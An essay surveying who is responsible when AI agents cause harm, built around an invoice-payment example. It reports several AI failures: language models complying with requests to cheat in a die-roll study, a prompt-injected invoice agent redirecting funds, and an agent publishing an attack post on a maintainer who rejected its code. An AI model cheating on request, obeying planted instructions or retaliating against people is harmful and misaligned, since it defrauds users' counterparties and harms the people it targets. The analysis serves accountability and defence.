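An artillery officer cannot know where every shell will land, but answers for the stray ones because firing meant accepting the risk. Sparrow considers this reply and accepts it for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for a machine that chooses its own targets. An army may buy such a machine because it is more reliable than a shell, so its autonomy cannot just be a lack of reliability. Sparrow compares using the machine to sending a child to kill someone. The child may hit the target more dependably than a bomb would, but the commander does not control what the child does, and the child is too young to be fully responsible.

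The comparison supports only part of his argument. People do blame commanders who send children to fight, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children and using them in combat. But that crime was recruiting and using the children, not committing the killings they carried out. Someone can be to blame for letting the wrong agent make a decision without being to blame for what the agent decides.

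The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that control over risk is enough to close the gap. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but does have control over the risk of it. He is disputing the claim that nobody has enough control. Matthias had anticipated a similar argument in a footnote, where he objects that a statistical fact, such as that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility.

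That dismissal is too quick, because the invoice firm's owner can know that a payment will almost certainly go wrong without knowing which one. Suppose the firm's tests find that the agent makes a serious mistake in one payment out of 1,000. With 400 payments a month, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about one in three in any month and more than 99 per cent over a year. The owner can limit the harm by capping the size of payments the agent may make. An owner who lets the agent pay any amount has taken a foreseeable risk with other people's money as well as the firm's.

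Many apparent gaps disappear in this way. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, describes Peter Königs's view that responsibility gaps are a "philosophical mirage" because the harms come from the recklessness or malice of developers and users. This is surely right about an agent that someone installed without testing. But it does not cover the misread invoice, where the owner tested the agent, capped its payments and still lost money. That owner was not reckless, because the risk was reasonable.

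Gong (2025) tries to cover the remaining cases with a rule that does not require recklessness. Where nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to those who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit personally. Under this rule, responsibility would fall on the owner of the invoice firm, who installed the agent to save on wages, and not on an employee who had no say in it. Gong claims that in theory every gap contains somebody who meets both conditions. One of Matthias's examples makes this doubtful. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this made false alarms more common, and a false alarm can seriously harm a patient. A charity that installed the program might expect no personal benefit. Even where someone does meet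 both conditions, that person may only be the fairest one to bear the loss, and may not deserve blame.

It is also unclear how much blame the decision to delegate can support. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our best theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear, so there can be a gap even when somebody is partly to blame. Suppose two firms install the same untested agent on the same day. One loses €40,000 and the other, by luck, loses nothing. If blame depends on the risk they took, both owners deserve the same amount, and the one who lost the money will seem to be blamed too little. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and it arises just as much with two careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. The difficulty is real, but agents did not create it, and people still hold careless drivers responsible.

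### Answering without being to blame

Some replies accept that nobody deserves blame but argue that somebody can still be responsible. Daniel Tigard, whose view Da Silva describes, argues that people confuse different ways of holding someone responsible. Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, somebody may still owe an explanation for it. The owner of the invoice firm can explain why the firm chose this agent, what the tests found and why the limit was €5,000. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this kind of answering as central, both before and after an act.

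There is a limit to what people can answer for, and it matters a good deal with language models. Buddeberg points out that if nobody understands why a system reached a result, no human intermediary can justify that result. At best, they can explain what they meant to achieve by using the system. So the owner can justify having an agent, but not this €4,050 payment. Explaining the purpose is probably good enough for a sum that size, but a patient whom a system has wrongly diagnosed with cancer might reasonably want a fuller justification.

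Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci have therefore proposed four responsibility gaps instead of one. Da Silva lists them: no one is culpable, people are less able to reflect on and explain what they do, the public cannot get reasons, and those who work with a technology don't understand well how their own actions relate to it. He warns against treating these as a single problem, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, software that explains its decisions would help the public get reasons but would not make anyone culpable.

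Maximilian Kiener, as Da Silva describes his argument, begins with a dilemma for anyone who would hold the chief executive or the commander responsible simply because of their position. If the executive was at fault, there was never a responsibility gap. If the executive was not at fault, it is unclear how they could have any blame to accept. Kiener's solution, which he draws from David Enoch, is that people can *take* responsibility after the event and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. For example, the owner can telephone the supplier, apologise without blaming the software, and pay what is due.

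People do take responsibility in this way, and the injured party often gets most of what they wanted. But Enoch himself believes that nobody can choose to be blameworthy, so there is still nobody to blame. The proposal also depends on goodwill. An owner who declines to take responsibility may have behaved badly, but declining doesn't make them guilty of the original mistake. Da Silva also wonders whether a new chief executive can sincerely apologise for something that happened before they arrived. Taking responsibility works best when the person already had some connection with the harm.

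### Whether the gap is new, and whether it is bad

Organisations produced cases like this long before they had software agents. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault for what might seem a fitting penalty. Philip Pettit, who uses this example, also describes a committee of three in an employee-owned firm. The committee will cut everyone's pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question, so each opposes the cut. But every question passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes through, and each member can truthfully tell anyone who complains that they were against it.

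If Llorca Albareda is right that the gap comes down to many hands or collective responsibility, it is not a new problem. That explanation fits the Therac-25, where many people made mistakes, and the ferry. It fits the misread invoice less well, because there are no small faults to add up. Treating the firm as a single responsible body does not help either if the firm as a whole was careful. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and describes the situation as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, which is a fair description of most accidents with software.

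Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others, one for difficulty in finding out who is to blame and one for misaligned control. The distinction is useful in practice because the two problems have different remedies. If the invoice firm cannot establish whether the agent, a supplier's portal or an employee changed a bank account number, it needs better records. If only the developer can correct the way the agent reads decimal points, but the owner has to answer for the payments, better records will not help and somebody has to reassign control. Neither concept applies when everyone knows what happened, the right people had control and the loss occurred anyway. Veluwenkamp has left something out only if such a loss calls for blame.

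Accidents for which nobody is responsible often pose no moral problem. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with a sandstorm in the way and a long radio delay. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that the person responsible is "In fact, nobody", and he sees no scandal in this, since society bears the losses from such accidents. He then gives the vehicle software that learns about terrain, lets it fall into another hole, and treats the result as a problem for morality. Nobody had enough control in either version, but the second kind of accident comes from a design that people chose and will use repeatedly, so it matters more who chose it and how carefully.

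On Himmelreich's definition, which Da Silva quotes, the second vehicle may still leave a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something with only minimal agency does a thing for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same would be. The misread invoice meets this definition if the owner and the developer were careful. But a human bookkeeper would deserve blame for misreading the figure because people can pay attention and sometimes fail to. If the agent has no comparable failing, the loss is more like a burst pipe than a careless mistake, and there may be nobody to blame.

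John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Sometimes every option does harm and someone has to choose. Suppose the invoice firm has enough cash this week to pay only one of two small suppliers, and the other may fail. Da Silva sets out the three responses that Danaher considers: the owner can pretend that the choice is not tragic, bear the burden of making it, or delegate it. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine is sometimes best, even if it leaves nobody responsible, because the machine feels no anguish and people are spared it. This may be right for a hospital that has to ration a drug under rules that the public has debated. It is less attractive for the owner of a small firm. The unpaid supplier will want a reason, and the owner's wish to avoid thinking about the choice is a poor one. The owner also has to answer for the decision to delegate.

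Another way to close the gap is to give the machine a share of the responsibility, and ordinary people seem ready to do so. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, which pools the results of psychological experiments, found that people treat certain AI systems as moral agents even when they do not think them conscious or free. People also hold the users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even when they see nothing wrong in what those humans contributed. These results are evidence of how people use the word "responsibility", but people can be wrong about who is responsible. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, and the reasons against blaming an agent for a payment likewise do not depend on what most people think.

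Not everyone would accept that last step so easily. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute about gaps to an older one that goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Some philosophers think that capacities such as control make a person responsible, and that others may hold the person responsible only because they already are. Others, following Strawson, think that our practices of resentment, praise and forgiveness determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon looked for writers who combine the second view with a belief in responsibility gaps and found none. That makes sense, because practices can change to suit new technology in a way that capacities cannot. But those who hold the second view also need some way to say that a practice is mistaken, and they usually require that a response be fitting. They then have to ask whether it is fitting to resent an owner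 for a payment that no reasonable care would have prevented, which is much the same question everyone else has to answer.

The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow feared. It remains when the people involved took reasonable care but the agent did something that a human would have been to blame for. This is tolerable for most office work, as long as somebody will explain what happened and put things right. It is much harder to tolerate when an agent kills someone, and Sparrow's conclusion is more persuasive in that case.

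### Blame that lands on the nearest person

People sometimes keep looking for someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. Danaher, in earlier work that Oimann and Tollon discuss, argued that humans naturally want to see wrongdoers punished, and that machines will increasingly leave this desire without a proper target. He called this a retribution gap. People can easily blame the wrong person instead, and the easiest person to blame is usually whoever was closest to the machine.

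In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Much of the public story afterwards focused on the pilots' failure at something basic. But automation had left them with very little practice at this kind of flying, and they had to take over when it was hardest. Elish describes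 a similar pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators there misjudged whether a valve had closed, partly because an indicator light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

The pilots still bear some blame, because they were trained professionals and pulling the nose up was a mistake. But it is disproportionate to put all the blame on the last human action, as in this story, and none on the arrangements that made a mistake so likely.

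Current advice on managing agents may deliberately create moral crumple zones. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) examines the common recommendation that every agent should have a named human owner. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 AI experts whether responsible governance is bound to fail if it treats agents as making decisions on their own, and 72 per cent thought so. The article reporting the results advised organisations to name an accountable human for every decision and to govern the whole system, including the developers and the deploying company. SmarterArticles observes that a name is much easier to produce than a well-governed system, and that a court or a newspaper will look for the name first. An organisation in a hurry may well name someone and neglect the wider governance.

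For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who already live with this arrangement. They spoke to each for about an hour and a half at their workplace. In healthcare, the software made suggestions and the clinicians decided. In management, it directed the work, for instance by drawing up shifts. In finance, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the decision to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one bank worker, quoted by SmarterArticles. Lee and colleagues call the software's role in finance that of an arbiter. They say it creates an accountability-authority asymmetry for workers, who must still account for decisions that the software now makes.

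The study is small. Lee and colleagues chose the three fields for contrast, so the results don't show how common each role is, and the differences between the roles may partly come from differences between banks and hospitals. Most of the systems were also narrower than a language-model agent. But in a separate field study, described in Harvard Business Review in July 2026, Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology for several years and found that they too were expected to defend decisions "they did not make". When these workers could not keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept whatever the AI produced.

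*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns companies that build the most advanced AI, proposes a record for every important decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still have stopped or undone the decision, and what happened next. Its stated purpose is to prevent decisions from disappearing into committees, not to hold one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. Such a record can protect a junior employee because it also names the manager who overrode the warning, whereas an "agent owner" box on a form protects only the people it doesn't name.

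Naming a person as responsible for an agent's action is fair only under certain conditions. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes authorising an action from signing it. Whoever authorises an action must know what is uncertain about it and have a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse it, and they should answer for it in proportion to their influence and control. Buddeberg adds that a human who oversees an AI system must understand how that particular system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time for a critical review.

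Time is the easiest of these to check at the invoice firm. The employee has to approve 400 invoices a month. If the firm allows two hours a month for this, the employee has 18 seconds for each invoice, which is not long enough to open the purchase order. An employee who missed a perfect forgery for €900 in that time would be a crumple zone, and dismissing them would only hide how the firm had organised the work. But the forged invoice was for €40,000, which takes about a second to notice, and the employee did not read it at all. They deserve some blame even if they had only 18 seconds, and in that case the owner also deserves some for treating that as enough time for a check.

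### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for having enough control over an autonomous system to be responsible for what it does. They were thinking mainly of weapons and self-driving cars. Campaigners and diplomats had been demanding "meaningful human control" over weapons but had not agreed on what the phrase required. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on presumably does not have it.

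The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. A test for tracking is to ask whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different.

The second is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

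Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the machine when the harm occurs. A well-designed system could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching, while approving every step of a badly designed one might not be enough to control it. The account therefore answers Matthias as well as the case of the soldier with the button, because it denies that people must be able to predict each thing a machine does in order to control it.

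At the invoice firm, tracking fails partly because of the employee. The owner wants to pay real debts and not to pay forgers. The relevant facts include the unusual amount and, if the forger had supplied them, new bank details. An agent without access to past payments cannot respond to either. The employee's approval was meant to make up for that, but an employee who approves invoices without reading them would have approved this one even if the amount had been €400,000 or the supplier's name had been misspelt. The approval step therefore did not connect the payment to anybody's reasons.

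The tracing condition gives different results for the employee and the owner. Suppose nobody had told the employee what the agent checks, and they assumed it compared bank details with earlier invoices. They misunderstood what the agent could do, and may not have been in a position to know better. They still knew that their own task was to read the invoices, so they can deserve blame for neglecting it, but they cannot answer for the design of the whole arrangement. The owner chose the agent, could have asked the developer what it checks, and knew that suppliers and staff would hold the firm to account. The owner therefore meets the tracing condition, while the employee who clicked does not. The employee would also meet it if the firm had trained them and put them in charge of the agent's settings.

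This account leaves two questions open. The first is how much somebody must understand, since nobody can follow a language model's calculation from beginning to end. The sensible reading is that the person needs to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* similarly says that reconstructing every operation of a model is not feasible for an executive and not necessarily informative. The second question is whose reasons the system should track when they conflict. The owner may want to hold on to cash until the last day, while the supplier has a contract and wages to pay. An agent that tracked the owner's wishes perfectly could treat the supplier very badly, so the account relies on the word "moral" in "relevant moral reasons" to rule that out.

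### "I never told it to"

An owner who wants something dishonest done may prefer not to ask for it explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether agents make this easier. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and received one US cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

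In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. Köbis and colleagues varied how participants instructed the program. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method of instruction was on offer, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first study.

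| How the participant acted | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Without delegating | Report each roll in person | 95% |
| By rules | State which number the program should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| By examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports from which the program would learn | 50% |
| By a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

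People asked for more cheating when they could be less explicit about it. To cheat by writing rules, they had to state that a one should become a six. With the dial, they only had to favour profit. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid it. They had not expected so many more people to cheat by writing explicit rules than by reporting in person, which suggests that having a machine in between makes some difference by itself.

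The drop to 15 per cent looks more dramatic than it should. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. A participant who moved it one notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that their main findings also held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The stakes were tiny, though, and someone who would cheat for 25 cents in an online experiment might be either more or less careful with a firm's accounts.

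Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 people did this, writing instructions for both a human and a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. When asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they lost money by refusing. Among the language models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. In a fourth study, which involved under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often, in about 60 per cent of cases. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for the agents of 2026, but the first two studies' findings about people do not depend on the model.

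Delegation can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game about a shared danger. It also describes an older experiment with human agents, in which people who had to share out money tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. The temptation to let somebody else do the unpleasant part therefore exists with human agents too. But a human agent may refuse, or talk about it later, and software makes delegating easy enough to do all day.

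These results weaken the excuse "I never told it to", but it can still hold in some cases. The people who set the dial to profit never told the program to misreport a roll, but they had a good idea of what it would do. Köbis and colleagues mention a real pricing program for landlords, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing. The strength of the excuse therefore depends on what the instruction encouraged. If the owner of the invoice firm tells the agent to keep as much cash in the bank as possible, and it begins to dispute valid invoices from suppliers too small to sue, the owner cannot use the excuse that nobody mentioned disputes. An instruction to pay suppliers on time does not encourage payments to forgers in the same way. If the agent makes such a payment, the owner did not ask for it, and the only question is whether they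 were careful enough.

An owner who wants to be able to use the excuse honestly can tell the agent what it must not do. In the die-roll study, general reminders about fairness had little effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be something like "never dispute an invoice that matches its purchase order". An owner who hesitates to write that probably understands what the agent might do without it.

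## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

So far, the owner of the invoice firm has known which agent made each payment because the firm had only one. But if the agent logged in with the owner's password, the bank's records would look the same as when the owner pays in person. Someone specific has to take the blame, explain what happened and pay compensation, so people must find out which agent acted, and for whom, before they can argue about who was careless. A name and a signature usually settle this for a human employee, but a program can run as a hundred copies at once, pass its work to another company's program, and stop running within hours.

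### Thin and thick identification

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Saturday morning in 2030. An agent on somebody's phone offers to speed up their home internet, and they tap "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends a group of small, cheap agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later the FBI is at the door, because the household has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist. The logs show which build of Claude approved the route, but nobody admits to running it.

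The story is fiction, but swarms of this kind exist. Arbel and colleagues mention a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

Thin identification ties an agent's act to a human or organisation. Thick identification distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting unit, which for Arbel and colleagues means one with its own coherent goals. At the invoice firm, thin identification would show that a payment came from the firm and not from an impostor. Thick identification would show that it came from the agent that misread €450 as €4,500 in March, and not from the copy that the firm set up in April to handle travel expenses.

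Thin identification is enough to hold people and companies liable. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. But Arbel and colleagues point out that even people who mean no harm have reasons to hide. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does, so other things being equal, they will prefer an agent that nobody can trace to them. Starting another copy of an agent is also far cheaper than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

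Arbel and colleagues want thick identification for a more ambitious purpose, which is to let the law act on agents directly:

1. The people who make and use agents often cannot foresee or monitor what the agents do, even when they take reasonable care.
2. Agents pursue goals and adjust to costs, so a penalty that gets in the way of an agent's goals will change its behaviour.
3. A penalty has this effect only if it falls on the agent whose goals produced the act.
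4. So the law has to be able to tell agents apart by their goals.

They illustrate the third step with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything Betty does, and the law would have to treat them as one agent.

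The third step is convincing, but the second is weaker for the agents people use now. An agent may well change its route when the old one becomes expensive, but as Schmitz and Bryson observed, its owner can rewrite its instructions overnight. (Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and humans would own, but this remedy mainly addresses liability.) Thick identification is still useful, because anyone who wants to correct or stop an agent has to find the right one. If the firm runs twenty copies and one has stored a forger's bank details in its notes, the owner needs to know which.

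It is not obvious what counts as one agent, though. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people may be identifying: the trained model, the agent configured with instructions and tools, the process running on a particular server, and the authority a person has delegated. Thousands of firms may use the same model. One configured agent may run as several processes at once, and its owner may replace the model inside it while keeping the instructions and the notes on suppliers. For paying invoices, the configured agent is probably the most useful unit, since that is what the owner sets up, corrects and switches off.

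### Authenticated delegation, step by step

A bank needs a way to tell an agent from the person it works for before it needs to decide how to count agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, contrasts impersonation with delegation. An agent that impersonates its user acts under the user's login, so the records don't show which of them acted. Under delegation, the agent presents a credential that identifies both itself and the user.

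South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out how to do this with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". For the invoice firm, it would go as follows:

1. **The owner's identity.** The owner logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. The provider issues a signed ID token, which is a small file that others can check. From this, the bank can verify who stands behind the agent, although only as well as the provider did. Some providers know little more than an email address.
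2. **The agent's credential.** The owner registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an ID token of its own. It has a unique identifier and may include the agent's capabilities and limitations. The bank can now tell the invoice agent from the owner, and from the firm's other agents.
3. **The signed grant.** The owner signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others, for example by a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anybody alters the original. The grant can also contain a scope and an expiry date, such as "pay supplier invoices from this account, up to €5,000 each, until 31 December". The bank can verify that this owner gave this authority to this agent.
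4. **The check.** When the agent requests a payment, the bank checks the signatures, makes sure that the grant is still valid, and compares the payment with the scope. A payment of €4,500 goes through. For €40,000, the bank can refuse or ask for a person's approval. A supplier can check a message in the same way. If one arrives in the firm's name asking for a refund of €4,050 to a new account, the supplier can find out whether the firm's agent sent it and whether the grant covers refunds at all.
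5. **The record.** The bank stores the payment together with both identities and the grant. If there is a dispute, the firm can show which agent paid and under whose authority, and whether an employee approved the payment separately.

The bank can enforce a scope only if it is precise enough for the bank's software to check, such as a limit of €5,000 rather than "nothing suspicious". South and colleagues therefore suggest that the owner describe the limits in ordinary language, that a language model translate them into formal rules, and that the owner review the result. They admit that the owner may overlook a mistake in the translation, particularly when the rules are long.

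None of this would have stopped the forged invoice, because the firm and its agent were genuine and an employee had approved the payment. The supplier was fake. South and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent and a criminal's agent could pose as the hospital. They propose that each side verify the other. If the supplier signed its invoices and the firm's agent checked the signatures, a forger would need the supplier's credentials as well as a convincing letterhead.

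A valid signature also does not prove that the authority behind it still covers the exact payment in question. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe several ways this can go wrong. They write for ChainIT, a company that sells a remedy, but the problems are real and affect human employees too. Somebody may change the payee's account after a manager has approved the invoice. Two requests may also read the same balance at the same moment. Suppose the firm has €10,000 left in its monthly limit, and two copies of the agent both check that figure before each paying €8,000. Each payment looks fine separately, but together they exceed the limit by €6,000. The remedy is to reserve the money before paying it, and to tie each approval to a hash of the payee, the amount and the other details, so that nobody can use the approval for a different payment.

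### What an agent ID should carry

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops a 2024 proposal by Chan and others for agent IDs. At a minimum, an ID would uniquely identify one instance of an agent, meaning the model with its memory and tools as it runs for a particular user. It could also link to documentation of the system, to certificates, and to the people or companies behind the agent. A bank might want to see which tools the invoice agent can use, how much it may do without a person, what it does with confidential data, and who checked this information.

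How far an agent's certificate can be trusted depends heavily on who did the checking. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In 2009 Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. An agent's certificate could mislead people in the same way, because dishonest operators have the most to gain from having one.

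In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's ID to its underlying model. Their design combines a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a link to the human who delegated the task. If somebody secretly swapped the model, the behaviour should no longer match the fingerprint. This would help a bank notice that it was no longer dealing with the model it had vetted. But firms also replace models for good reasons, such as a lower price, and would presumably have to update the ID every time.

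The most serious objection to agent IDs is that they make people easier to track. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. An identity provider that handles every login can also see which services a person's agent visits. These concerns can be partly addressed by linking an agent to a person without making the person's name public. A car's number plate shows strangers only a number, but the authorities can look up the driver if they have reason to. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only under set conditions, or an agent could prove that a real person is behind it without revealing who.

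This does not fully remove the problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even if nobody can read the credentials, someone can still observe when an agent presented them and to whom. Investigators need to link these events, but linking them reduces privacy. How much this matters depends on the task. The invoice firm loses very little privacy, since its bank already knows who it is. Someone whose agent is looking for a divorce lawyer or an HIV clinic loses a lot, and no one has a good reason to demand an ID for that search. Otsuka and colleagues sensibly suggest developing systems that impose strong requirements only where the risk is high.

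Criminals can also steal IDs. One defence is to bind a token to a secret key and require a fresh signature with every request, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This does not help when an attacker takes over the agent itself. For example, a forger might hide text in a PDF invoice that instructs the agent to send the money to another account. If the agent follows the instruction, the bank still sees a genuine agent with valid credentials and a genuine grant. The record would show whose agent it was and what it paid, but not that anybody at the firm wanted the payment. Because of such attacks, called prompt injection, Otsuka and colleagues describe current methods as authenticating the "container" of an identity and not its content.

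### When one agent calls another

So far the agent has dealt with the bank directly. It might instead ask a second agent, from another company, to convert a foreign invoice into euros, and that agent might call a third to look up the exchange rate. Chan and colleagues note that someone could also split a harmful task among several sub-agents, and that an ID could link the sub-agents' actions to the agent that created them.

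South and colleagues describe an exchange between a project management agent, Alice, and an accounting agent, Bob. Alice passes on the user's request for financial data, along with a description of what the user has authorised. Bob restates the authorisation precisely, for example as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one set of transactions. The system logs this version, and either Alice or the user approves it before Bob continues. This makes any misunderstanding visible early, but if Alice gives the approval, no human has checked it.

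Authority should only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. If the owner lets the invoice agent pay any approved supplier up to €5,000, the agent may let a second agent pay one supplier €900, but not €6,000. South, in the OpenID Foundation paper, describes two ways to enforce this. An agent can ask a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates, which takes longer but makes it easier to cancel authority. Or it can use a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. That is faster, but if the owner cancels the first agent's authority, there may be no immediate way to tell the agents further along. One precaution is to limit how many times a token can be used. If the second agent's token allows three payments of at most €900, the firm can lose no more than €2,700 through it, however late the cancellation arrives.

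According to Otsuka and colleagues, no protocol in use as of April 2026 could prove which person had authorised which agent to do what at the third or fourth step in a chain of delegation. This is partly because services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so a computer cannot always determine whether the authority one company's agent passes on is narrower than the authority it received from another company's agent.

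### How far this had got by late 2026

In October 2025 South judged that existing standards worked well for agents that stayed within one organisation and one set of logins, but much less well for agents that crossed between organisations, acted long after anyone had last logged in, or served several people with different permissions. Agents that operate a web browser as a person does, by clicking and typing, were harder still to handle because they bypass the connections where services check an agent's permissions. One proposal, Web Bot Auth, would let such agents cryptographically sign their web requests. Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, was among the companies supporting it.

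Payments have their own protocols. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs an "intent mandate" containing the instruction, then a "cart mandate" for the particular purchase. The agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the user has authorised the task in advance and the purchase meets the conditions exactly. This would give the invoice firm some protection in a dispute, since the owner could show what the instruction had been. It would also make it harder for the owner to falsely deny having given the instruction. Another protocol, KYAPay, combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so that an agent can pay a service where its principal has no account.

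Official standards were at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity for software agents. It covered authenticating, authorising and governing agents, preventing anyone from later denying an action, and controlling prompt injection. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a standards initiative for agents the same month. In April, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that the concept paper's aims were sound but that it lacked guidance a company could implement.

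Ordinary practice was further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Using a shared key was more common (45.6 per cent), which is roughly like giving the whole office one password. The organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1 per cent of them. Gravitee has an interest in such findings because it sells software in this area, but the gap is large.

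Some agents never register. If a company blocks every agent without official credentials, employees who find their own agents useful may run them where the company can't see them, which would make matters worse. Strict requirements also favour large firms, which have staff to manage credentials, over hobbyists and small businesses whose agents may be just as safe. Otsuka and colleagues see no clean solution. A bank can still insist on registration, because anyone who wants to move money has to go through a bank. A website that accepts contributions from strangers has much less power to require it.

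### The operator nobody could find

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him and accused him of prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. Willison (2026), a programmer, worked out what was probably running the account partly from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, which suggested OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

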